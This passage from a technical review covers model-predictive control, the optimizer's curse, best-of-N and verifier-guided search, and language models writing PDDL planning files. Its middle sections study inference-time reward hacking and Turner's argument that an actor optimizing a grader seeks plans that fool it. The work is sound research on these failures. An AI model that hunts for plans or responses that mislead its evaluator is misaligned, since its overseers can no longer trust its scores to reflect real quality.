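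A longer window would not easily replace the intermediate pictures, because prediction errors accumulate and the model was trained only on one- and two-step predictions. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC is also slow, at 16 seconds per action. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes per action, even with a one-step window and a tenth as many samples. V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before choosing one.

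### Parts tuned for performance

All these systems train their models and values to be accurate about something. An engineer can instead tune these parts to improve the controller's performance, whether or not they remain accurate. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the environment's true behaviour and cost and for the controller's versions of them. The distinction matters here because tuning for performance can make the controller's versions differ more from the true ones.

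In the machine-part example with the model that underestimates each action by half, a controller with a one-step window and the exact terminal cost of 1.618x² has a total cost 0.3% above the optimum. Tuning the terminal cost to minimize the actual cost gives 1.789x². The controller then removes 61.8% of the distance at each step, which is optimal, but it predicts a total cost of 2.236x² when the actual cost is 1.618x².

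The tuned terminal cost is the right setting even though it is an inaccurate prediction, because its error cancels the model's. Replacing the model with a perfect one and leaving the terminal cost unchanged would make performance slightly worse. The system is now optimized for the cost used in tuning rather than the formula that the controller minimizes.

Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, combine both approaches in one controller. They train a quadratic terminal value to predict the cost of the controller's own behaviour, which avoids TD-MPC2's mismatch. A neural network chooses the window length in each state, up to 50 steps, and learns from a cost that combines control performance with penalties for breaking constraints and for computation. They report that the learned choice outperformed every fixed window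 they compared it with, both in balancing a pendulum on a cart and in steering a vehicle around obstacles.

The penalty for computation is used only to train the network that chooses the window. It isn't part of the controller's explicit objective, but it still affects behaviour because it can shorten the window and so change which action looks best.

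## How search selects for the evaluator's errors

A planner that carries out the highest-scoring plan tends to choose one whose score is too high, even if the evaluator's errors average zero. This helps explain the inflated values in TD-MPC2, but the effect is statistical and doesn't depend on neural networks.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth less, on average, than its estimate.

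Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be an option's true value and v̂ its estimate, and let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the second because w has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

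Suppose a planner scores 100 equally good plans and picks the one with the highest score. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be on average 2.51 standard deviations, or about 0.25, above the plan's true value.

| Plans scored | Winner's average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
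| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

Choosing among these plans loses no value, because they are all equally good. But suppose they are all worth 0.5, and the planner could instead choose a familiar plan that is worth 0.7 and has an accurate score. At least one of the 100 will score above 0.7 about 90% of the time, and the planner will then choose a plan worth 0.2 less than the familiar one. Unequal errors also distort the choice. If ten of the 100 plans lead to unfamiliar states and have errors three times as large, the planner will choose one of those ten nearly 90% of the time.

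The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because noise then rarely changes which option scores highest. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures for this case, but the pattern remained.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls noisier estimates further towards the mean, much as Oren and colleagues' rule does for moves. When all estimates are equally noisy, this corrects the winner's score without changing which option wins, but it can change the choice when some are noisier than others. Ben-Haim points out that the probability distributions this requires are difficult to know.

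Another remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and estimate its value with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, finds that cross-fitting, a method of this kind, works best when the options are similar. To do this, a planner would need a second evaluator with independent errors, because running the same network again returns the same score.

### Maxima, averages and opponents

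A tree search makes a choice at every state, so the size of the bias depends on how the search combines scores. Suppose each state offers two actions, all states are equally good, and the evaluator's errors at the search limit are independent. The table shows the average error in the root's value, in standard deviations of a single score.

| Steps searched | Maximum at every step | Opponent chooses every second step | Averages below the first step |
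|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.03 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.77 | −0.17 | 0.20 |

Taking the maximum at every step means picking the highest score among all the final states. With two actions per step, there are 1,024 final states after ten steps, and the bias reaches about 3.2 standard deviations. Averaging lets independent errors cancel before the planner chooses an action at the root, but it also includes the scores of actions the planner would never take. AlphaZero's search falls between the two, and gets closer to taking the maximum as it concentrates its visits on fewer actions.

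An opponent's choices bias the search value downward, because minimizing selects positions that the evaluator underrates. This doesn't exactly cancel the upward bias from maximizing, and the sign of the remaining bias depends on who moves last. A robot planner or a language model searching for a solution has no opponent in its tree, so nothing offsets the upward bias. A real opponent can also steer the game towards the evaluator's errors, as the adversary trained against KataGo did.

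Nested choices have received less attention than single ones. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a 2007 article on decision trees with several levels that the blogger wrote with two colleagues. According to the post, three papers have cited the article in 20 years.

### Errors that plans share

An error shared equally by all plans does not change which one is chosen. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the winner is overrated on average. If the errors are always the same, that chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears. For the 100 plans, the overestimate would fall from 0.25 to 0.18 if half of the error variance were common to all of them.

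An error shared by only some plans is much more dangerous. For comparison, suppose that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that both the errors and the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of the winner's apparent advantage is then real, because the advantage divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With such errors, more search gains less than it appears to but never makes the expected result worse.

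Now suppose that a flaw in the evaluator causes one plan in 1,000 to outscore every ordinary plan, even though such a plan is worth 0.5 less than the average plan.

| Plans scored | True gain with noise only | True gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

A test on a few hundred random plans would probably miss a large error on a rare plan, so a small average error is weak protection. An evaluator with a root-mean-square error of ε can be wrong by ε√N about a plan that turns up once in N draws, and a planner that draws N plans will probably find it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case of this kind in which the expected loss is at least about 0.17ε√N. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the overestimate of the chosen plan grows only roughly as √(log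 N).

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N complete responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of what happens as N grows. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As N increased, the chosen response's proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed

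$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

where α and β are fitted constants and d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones. They chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The fall means that the proxy's errors can't all be independent normal noise.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern when they scored responses against known correct answers instead of a gold model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, accuracy on grade-school maths problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model ranked one wordy, wrong solution near the top of 1,000 responses, and ranked a short, correct solution to another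 problem 976th. Accuracy might peak at a much larger N with larger models or better reward models.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the true reward starts to fall. They state a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows, whatever the true reward function. This seems too general. Suppose responses are worth 1 if their proxy scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.40 for one sample, 0.61 for three, 0.07 for 30 and 0.63 for 1,000. The claim holds if true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. This plausibly describes many reward models, but it needs to be checked.

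### Tree search with a verifier

A system can also score unfinished solutions and drop the low-scoring ones early. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this with beam search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. At each step, the language model writes eight continuations of each partial solution still in the search. A verifier, another trained network, scores them all, and the search keeps the highest-scoring eighth.

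They compared this with writing the same number of complete solutions independently, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table shows the search's advantage in percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the search used a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

| Problem level | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
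|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The comparison favors the search, which generated roughly eight times as much text for the same number of complete solutions. A second kind of verifier, which judges whether each step is correct, also lost its early advantage.

Between 77% and 89% of the search's failures occurred because the verifier rejected every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Independent sampling can't fail this way. Generating more candidates at the first step made it more likely that at least one was good, but the verifier became little better at keeping a good one, and sometimes became worse.

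This is a failure of coverage, whereas best-of-N fails in its final choice. Both failures get worse when the material is unfamiliar to the evaluator. Yu, Li and Wang used models with 7 billion parameters and did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would solve the problem.

### Turner's argument

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people shouldn't build advanced AI systems around a search for highly rated plans. He imagines designers who want a system that makes diamonds. They train a "grader" to predict how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an "actor" to find the plans that the grader rates highest.

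Even if training works perfectly, the actor's goal is a high rating, and it pursues diamonds only to the extent that they raise that rating. Some plans would get extremely high ratings because they mislead the grader, and a thorough enough search will find them. A better grader makes fewer mistakes, but the actor still searches for plans that exploit the remaining ones.

Turner's alternative is a system that values diamonds directly. Its values would influence which plans it thinks of and how it develops them, but it would not search for inputs that score highly on those values. It would also have a reason to avoid plans that might fool its own judgement, since being fooled would mean fewer diamonds. Its values could be imperfect without causing disaster, because nothing would be optimizing against them.

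The argument depends on the evaluator having large errors that search can reach. If the errors are independent normal noise, thorough search still finds better plans on average. The best-of-N results show that real reward models can have worse errors than this, and that a few hundred samples can be enough to find them. KataGo also has serious errors, but it still plays at a superhuman level unless an opponent steers the game into positions that trigger them.

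Critics have also questioned the alternative, because training might give a system slightly wrong values, and a capable system would then choose plans that serve them. Some add that planning against a learned reward may be unavoidable when a system has no good behaviour to copy and cannot learn by self-play. Turner's argument identifies a real weakness in one design, but we would need to know that training can produce the right values before preferring the other.

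### Ways to limit the damage

A system can avoid some of these errors by searching less, since an agent that considers two or three plans is unlikely to find a rare one that its evaluator scores too highly. In the example with the flaw, scoring about 30 plans works better than scoring 100. Searching less also gives up the improvement that more search would have brought, and it requires knowing when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues calculate the stopping point from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, so their method needs some access to the true reward.

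Limiting the number of plans doesn't help if the process that generates them is biased toward the evaluator's errors. If a network learned to write plans by maximizing the evaluator's score, training has already selected for those errors, and even the network's first plan may exploit one.

Another option is to select less strictly. Khalaf and colleagues chose responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. When the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, this gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response, from around 50 samples onward. In beam search, Yu, Li and Wang found that random selection preserved a correct path up to 11.8 percentage points more often. On the hardest problems, almost ignoring the verifier's scores worked best, which suggests that the verifier was contributing little.

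Another approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. They treated a large prediction error as a sign that a response was unusual and lowered its score accordingly. The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

| Scoring method | Grade-school maths | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
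| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, the system did better without the reward model's score. The penalty cannot catch errors on responses that look ordinary, and it can reject good responses because they are unusual. Training the second network to predict more accurately made the method slightly less effective, apparently because the network became good at predicting unusual responses too.

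A system can also stay close to a trusted policy, usually the language model before any optimization. The prior in AlphaZero's search has a similar effect, which weakens as the search budget grows. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing divergence from this policy during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Yu, Wu and Block consider a related method for best-of-N too conservative because it discourages all unusual responses, including the better ones.

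How far it is worth moving depends on how much the evaluator has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. If D is the allowed divergence, M is the number of human comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

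$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. At best, the system picks the best relevant response among those covered, and the best of n normal values grows as √(2 log n). Increasing the amount of relevant data, pM, from 1,000 to 1 million therefore raises this limit by only about 40%. For best-of-N, D is about log N − 1, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to pM. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, formulas of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

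An exact verifier keeps the evaluator's errors out of the final choice. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so if a system samples proofs independently, drawing more can only improve its chance of success. Yu, Li and Wang note that coverage is then what matters. A learned evaluator that guides the search can still discard every promising line, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid proof. However, someone must state the task precisely enough for a program to check, and if they state it wrongly, as with a misstated PDDL goal, the checker will accept a correct solution to the wrong problem.

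## Language models that write problems for classical planners

A classical planner checks exactly whether a plan reaches the goal, so it doesn't need a learned evaluator. When a language model writes the planner's input, errors enter before planning starts, in the description of the task.

### From request to plan

Liu, Jiang and colleagues presented an early system of this kind, LLM+P, in 2023. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other programs plan, so they advocated a broader family of designs called LLM-Modulo.

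To see how the pipeline works, suppose a courier company receives this request: "Take the vaccine and the records to the clinic. We need the van back at the depot afterwards." The domain file describes what a van can do. Its entry for driving might be:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - van ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (van-at ?v ?to) (not (van-at ?v ?from))))
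```

The words with question marks stand for any van or place. The van must be at the starting place, and a road must lead to the destination. Afterwards the van is at the destination and no longer at the starting place. Two similar entries describe loading and unloading a parcel.

The problem file describes this particular job:

```
(:objects van1 - van
          vaccine records - parcel
          depot clinic - place)
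(:init (van-at van1 depot)
       (parcel-at vaccine depot) (parcel-at records depot)
       (road depot clinic) (road clinic depot))
(:goal (and (parcel-at vaccine clinic)
            (parcel-at records clinic)
            (van-at van1 depot)))
```

The shortest plan has six actions: load both parcels, drive to the clinic, unload both, and drive back. A validator, such as the widely used program VAL, can then replay the plan to check that each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and that the goal holds at the end.

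### What the planner guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns can be carried out from the initial state and reaches the goal. It is complete if it always finds a plan when one exists, given enough time and memory. The delivery problem has only 18 states, because the van can be in two places and each parcel in three (the depot, the clinic or the van). A complete planner can check every state reachable from the initial one and report that no plan exists if none of them meets the goal.

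Both guarantees are relative to the files. "The goal" means the conditions in the problem file, and a plan "can be carried out" if the action definitions in the domain file allow it. The validator reads the same files, so it can catch a bug in the planner but not a mistake in the translation.

Within one set of files, the system's choices are fully consistent by the earlier theory's standard. If we score each state by the fewest actions needed to reach the goal, the scores satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so a planner that finds shortest plans stays consistent when it replans.

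### A valid plan for the wrong task

Now suppose the language model treats the sentence about needing the van as background and leaves the last condition out of the goal:

```
(:goal (and (parcel-at vaccine clinic)
            (parcel-at records clinic)))
```

The planner returns a five-action plan that ends with the van at the clinic, although the company will need the van at the depot. The file is well formed, the plan is as short as possible, and the validator accepts it.

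Searching for the shortest plan makes this kind of omission harmful. Driving back takes an action, so the planner includes it only if the goal requires it. A person who forgot the instruction might still have driven back out of habit.

A correct goal can still lead to the same wrong plan if the model also writes the domain file and omits the part of "drive" that removes the van from its old location. The van then counts as being in both places after one trip, so the full goal holds after five actions and the planner again leaves the van at the clinic.

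### Errors that feedback can catch

Many pipelines send error messages from the parser and planner back to the language model and prompt it to correct its output. In the delivery problem, this feedback would reveal only some mistakes.

| Mistake in the files | Result | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal mentions a parcel missing from the object list | The checker rejects the file | Yes |
| The road from clinic to depot is missing | No plan reaches the full goal | Yes |
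| The goal omits the van's return | Valid plan with five actions | No |
| Driving doesn't remove the van from its old location | Valid plan with five actions | No |
| The vaccine starts at the clinic | Valid plan with four actions, and the vaccine stays at the depot | No |

Even when the planner detects an error, its feedback doesn't determine the right correction. If the road back is missing, the model can make the problem solvable either by adding the road or by deleting the requirement to return. Deleting a goal condition can never make a solvable problem unsolvable, because any plan that meets all the conditions also meets the remaining ones. A repair loop that stops at the first solvable file therefore does nothing to prevent the model from deleting necessary goal conditions.

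Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested a loop of this kind. The loop prompts the model to make small edits that preserve the task's meaning, and stops when the planner finds a plan or after a fixed number of rounds. In their example of a successful repair, a delivery problem was missing a connection between two locations.

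The tests used 1,000 problems from 13 planning domains, with descriptions that a program had generated from the reference files. For Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, fine-tuning on examples raised the share of parseable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%. Adding the feedback loop raised it only to 80.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the loop raised the share from 77.2% to 78.9%, but the files' average overlap with the facts in the reference files, which represent the intended problems, fell slightly, from 81.2% to 80.8%.

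Jiang and colleagues also compare the Llama pipeline with larger models that write plans directly. On a set of logistics problems, the pipeline scored 78.0% and the best of the larger models scored 56.8%. The comparison may favour the pipeline, because the paper defines planner success as finding a plan for the generated file, which can happen even when the file's goal is incomplete.

### Adding a critic

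Rosa and colleagues use a second language model as a critic to catch the remaining errors. Their pipeline accepts a file only if it passes checks by the parser, domain checker, planner, validator and critic. A file that fails any check can be repaired up to twice.

The critic was unreliable in a small manual check. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs, half of which the critic had accepted. Three of the 12 accepted files misstated the task, and eight of the 12 rejected files were faithful to it. The critic's verdict matched the human judgement in 13 cases, close to the 12 expected by chance. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of output, so these figures aren't estimates of the critic's overall error rates.

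Wrong objections can do damage. In one test with GPT-4.1-mini on 60 problems, repair increased the number of accepted files from 24 to 25 but reduced the number that matched the reference from 40 to 34. Some of the lost matches may have been harmless rewordings of the same problem, but the loop could not distinguish these from harmful changes.

### How often accepted files state the wrong task

Measuring translation errors directly requires a way to decide whether two PDDL files describe the same task. Two files can use different object names and list facts in a different order but still describe the same task, so comparing their text isn't enough. Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts, fills in any facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs are equivalent. This works only for domains for which someone has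 written the necessary rules.

Rosa and colleagues used this test where they could. Elsewhere they used a stricter one, which requires the same objects, initial facts, goal and quantity to optimize but allows different names. The table shows, for prompts with one worked example, how many files each model's pipeline accepted and how many matched under the stricter test. Each test had about 60 problems.

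| Problems | GPT-4.1-mini: accepted | Matched | GPT-5.5: accepted | Matched | Opus 4.7: accepted | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58% | 42% | 98% | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| Depot, logistics and satellite | 48% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| With durations or numbers | 73% | 7% | 97% | 13% | 100% | 22% |

The low figures in the last row may understate how many files were correct, because the stricter test can reject a correct file that is written differently from the reference. On the Planetarium problems without a worked example, every file from Opus 4.7 was equivalent to the reference under the graph test, but only 77% passed the stricter test. Files with numbers allow even more ways to write the same problem, although Rosa and colleagues also found real errors in them, such as missing optimization targets and incomplete starting values.

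The graph test gives a better estimate of how many wrong files the pipeline accepts. Without a worked example, GPT-5.5 completed 59 Planetarium problems. Its pipeline accepted all 59 files, but four were not equivalent to the reference. Those four had passed every check available to a system without a reference file. The problems are small, and their descriptions are precise and close to the PDDL, so the rate for ordinary requests could be much higher.

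### The format matters

Some errors depend more on what the format requires the model to write than on whether the model understands the request. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks whose steps take different lengths of time and can overlap, as in cooking a meal. The system had to find the schedule that finished earliest.

One study compared PDDL2.1, which extends PDDL with durations, with the input format of CP-SAT, a general constraint solver. In one experiment, four language models either wrote the solver's input directly or only listed the steps, durations and dependencies, which an ordinary program then converted into the solver's format. The researchers also gave the program the correct list, with no language model involved. The tasks had 10 to 100 steps.

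| What the language model wrote | Correct with PDDL2.1 | Correct with CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's complete input | 0.1% | 83.4% |
| A list for a program to convert | 79.3% | 92.8% |
| Nothing (correct list supplied) | 83.9% | 100% |

The models could extract most of the information. (The text of the paper's appendix gives lower figures for the converted PDDL lists, between 54.8% and 64.4% depending on the model, but these conflict with the appendix's table.) In the last row, about a sixth of the PDDL2.1 attempts failed even with perfect information, because of problems converting the list, running the planner or reading its output.

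Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of direct PDDL to the number of entries that must agree. In CP-SAT, the model writes one constraint to put step 2 before step 4. In PDDL2.1, it has to declare a fact meaning that step 2 is finished, make step 2 produce it, make step 4 require it, and include it in the goal. If one of these entries is missing, the planner may still find a schedule, but for a different task.

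Independent errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between PDDL and CP-SAT. A 100-step task in this benchmark has 271 dependencies on average. In PDDL, that means 271 preconditions, plus a declaration, an effect and a goal condition for each step, for a total of 571 entries. If a model got each entry right 99.9% of the time, 56% of its files would have no mistakes. CP-SAT needs only the 271 constraints, so the figure would be 76%. This 20-point gap is much smaller than the observed one, so the models must have made the same mistakes repeatedly, or the test must have rejected some correct files.

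There are signs of both. Zhang and colleagues found that models often added preconditions that the request didn't contain. But in the main experiment, Gemini 3 Flash's PDDL files for ten-step tasks led to the correct finishing time in 96% of cases, although none of the files counted as correct. According to the paper's diagnostics, PDDL files for tasks of this size contained on average only about 12% of the required dependencies. If so many were really missing, the planner could have scheduled most steps at once, and its plans would usually have finished too early.

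The paper's own example of an incomplete goal supports the same conclusion. That goal requires all five steps to be done and lacks only a second set of facts meant to record the same thing. The test probably missed dependencies and goals that models had written in an unexpected form. A conversion program always uses the expected form, so the jump from 0.1% to 79.3% may overstate how much the list improved the translation.

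Another of their tests, Robo Challenge, avoids much of this difficulty because a simulator runs the finished schedules. On 140 kitchen tasks, direct PDDL2.1 files led to a correct schedule 51.1% of the time, and CP-SAT files 98.8%. When the language models wrote the schedules themselves, without a solver, 39.8% of the schedules were correct.

### Two phrasings, two goals

If the courier company had written "bring the van back to the depot" instead of "we need the van back at the depot afterwards", the model might have included the missing condition. The planner would then be consistent under either wording, but with a different goal for each. Sampling the model twice on the same wording can also produce different goals. The combined system has one set of preferences for each file it writes, and the planner does nothing to make the files consistent with each other.

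*Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (2023) mentions that people can state the same goal in different ways and leave out details that a listener has to supply from general knowledge. It is hard to find direct measurements of how often different wording or missing details change the goal in a PDDL file, because most experiments score one file per request against a reference.

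*MobiAgent* (2026) reports a related test on household robots. Two systems, RoboClaw and MobiAgent, both used GPT-5.4 to divide four tasks into subtasks, with each task phrased in three equivalent ways. RoboClaw described the subtasks in free-form text, while MobiAgent chose them from a fixed list of skills.

| Task | RoboClaw's subtasks | MobiAgent's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Push a radio | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
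| Dispose of trash | 6, 12, 3 | 12, 12, 12 |
| Stack storage | 4, 2, 2 | 10, 9, 10 |
| Fetch a beer | 5, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 10 |

The gap between the longest and shortest list averaged 3.25 subtasks for RoboClaw and 1.0 for MobiAgent. This is weak evidence about goals, since lists of the same length can describe different work, and a longer list may just divide the same work more finely. But it suggests that a fixed vocabulary makes the output less sensitive to wording. A fixed PDDL domain file similarly restricts the vocabulary, but the model still selects the goal conditions.

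We can't infer how often a model's samples agree from how accurate they are. Suppose a model states the goal correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and different each time, two samples for the same request will disagree 19% of the time. If it always misreads the same 10% of requests in the same way, two samples will never disagree. Taking the most common goal among three samples would raise accuracy to about 97% in the first case and leave it at 90% in the second. Whether search could correct a chess or Go network also depended on whether the errors were scattered or shared.

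A model can succeed equally often in two runs of an experiment while writing different files for many of the same problems, so comparing only the average scores doesn't show whether it writes the same files each time. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, found similar average scores when they ran one of their experiments three times with DeepSeek-Flash.

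### When the model has to guess

The delivery request contained everything the planner needed. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when some of that information is missing. In their main test, an agent has to fetch a coin in a building with nine rooms. The agent knows which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect.

Standard PDDL can't express this uncertainty. A planner treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so leaving out a door tells it there isn't one. The language model can either list only the doors the agent has seen and set a nearer goal, such as entering an unexplored room, or guess the missing doors and let the planner find a complete route to the coin. Huang and colleagues call these conservative and aggressive commitment. In some runs, they also gave the aggressive version statistics, such as one room lying west of another 83% of the time.

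The table shows the average number of failed attempts per problem when Gemini-3-Flash wrote the PDDL, over 100 problems.

| Facts in the file | Failed attempts | Caused by a guessed door |
|---|---|---|
| Observed doors only | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Observed and guessed doors | 2.89 | 2.38 |
| The same, with statistics | 2.11 | 1.29 |

With the statistics, the aggressive methods, which guess, needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model than the conservative ones. Which approach is better depends on whether a failed action has minor consequences, like a wrong click, or serious ones, like a ruined laboratory procedure. Huang and colleagues also tried starting with guesses and switching to observed facts after several failures, which was a reasonable compromise for two of the three models they tested.

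The models treated the statistics almost as facts. Once an 83% chance is written into the initial state as a fact, the problem file no longer records the uncertainty, so a plan can be sound for the file and still fail in the environment. A route through three doors, each 83% likely, would work only 57% of the time if the chances were independent, but the planner would treat it as certain and choose it over a slightly longer route that the agent had already seen.

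The statistics in this experiment were accurate because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems themselves. They didn't test inaccurate statistics, which would probably make the agent fail more often, although each rejected move would give it a chance to correct the file.

### Rewriting the files during a task

A system that acts in stages may ask the language model for new planning files at each stage. New observations should change the plan, but the model can also lose or alter information that hasn't changed, so the system may abandon a plan for no good reason. This inconsistency over time comes from the model's translation, since the planner behaves the same way at every stage.

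Huang and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-Flash used only observed facts, it averaged 1.59 failed attempts per problem, 1.52 of them because the file gave the wrong location for the agent. Typically the model had copied the starting location instead of updating it. Giving Gemini-3-Flash the statistics increased the number of failures in which it contradicted known facts from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some cases, the model put back a door that the agent had already found to be missing, because the door was likely according to the statistics.

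A simple remedy is to keep the old specification and change only what the new information affects. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a version of the kitchen tasks where new orders, deadlines and equipment failures come up during the work. When the language model rewrote the whole specification after each event, CP-SAT produced a correct schedule 46.1% of the time. This rose to 84.5% when the system fixed the completed and current actions in place and the model updated only the affected constraints.

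| Model | Rewrite everything | Update only what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 72.1% | 85.0% |

In one GPT-5-mini failure, a potato was already boiling when a new event arrived. The model correctly identified that mashing had to wait until the boiling finished, but its new specification referred to the boiling as an action that it hadn't listed, so the solver's input checker rejected the file. Updating the old specification instead of writing a new one leaves fewer opportunities for such mistakes. It would also preserve any error in the original goal, so it makes the system more consistent over time without making the first translation more accurate.

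### Models that write a search heuristic

A language model can also help a planner without describing the task. Most classical planners decide which states to examine first by using a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. In the delivery problem, a simple heuristic would count the parcels not yet at the clinic and add one if the van is away from the depot.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write heuristics in Python. The human-written PDDL files came from a planning competition. For each domain, a model wrote 25 heuristics, and the researchers kept the one that let a planner solve the most training problems. They then tested it on new and generally much larger problems. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the largest training problem had 29 blocks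 and the largest test problem had 488.

The table shows how many test problems the planner solved with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. FF is a standard heuristic that works in any domain. DeepSeek R1 was the most successful of the five language models.

| Domain | No heuristic | FF | Written by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 |
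| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| All eight domains (720 problems) | 120 | 243 | 373 |

In Floortile, the generated heuristic was worse than FF, and the planner ran out of time or memory on more problems. But every plan it found was valid. The search returns a plan only when it reaches a state that meets the goal in the problem file, and it reaches new states only through the actions in the domain file. The heuristic affects the order in which the planner examines states, but it can't change the goal or the actions.

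AlphaZero relies more heavily on its evaluator than the planner does, because its search usually stops before the end of the game and uses the network's scores in place of results. The planner returns a plan only if it reaches the goal, whatever the heuristic estimates. If the heuristic ranked the 18 states of the delivery problem in exactly the wrong order, the planner would examine more of them but still find a plan that delivers both parcels and returns the van.

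A poor heuristic can still make the plan longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues used greedy best-first search, which always examines the state with the lowest estimate next and returns the first plan it finds. In the delivery problem, that plan might include extra van trips back and forth.

A heuristic can also make the planner miss a plan by giving a solvable state an infinite estimate. Many planners take an infinite estimate to mean that the goal is unreachable from that state, so they discard the state. If every route to the goal passes through such states, the planner will wrongly report failure. Corrêa and colleagues therefore prompt the model to give every solvable state a finite estimate. Breaking that rule can make the planner incomplete but not unsound.

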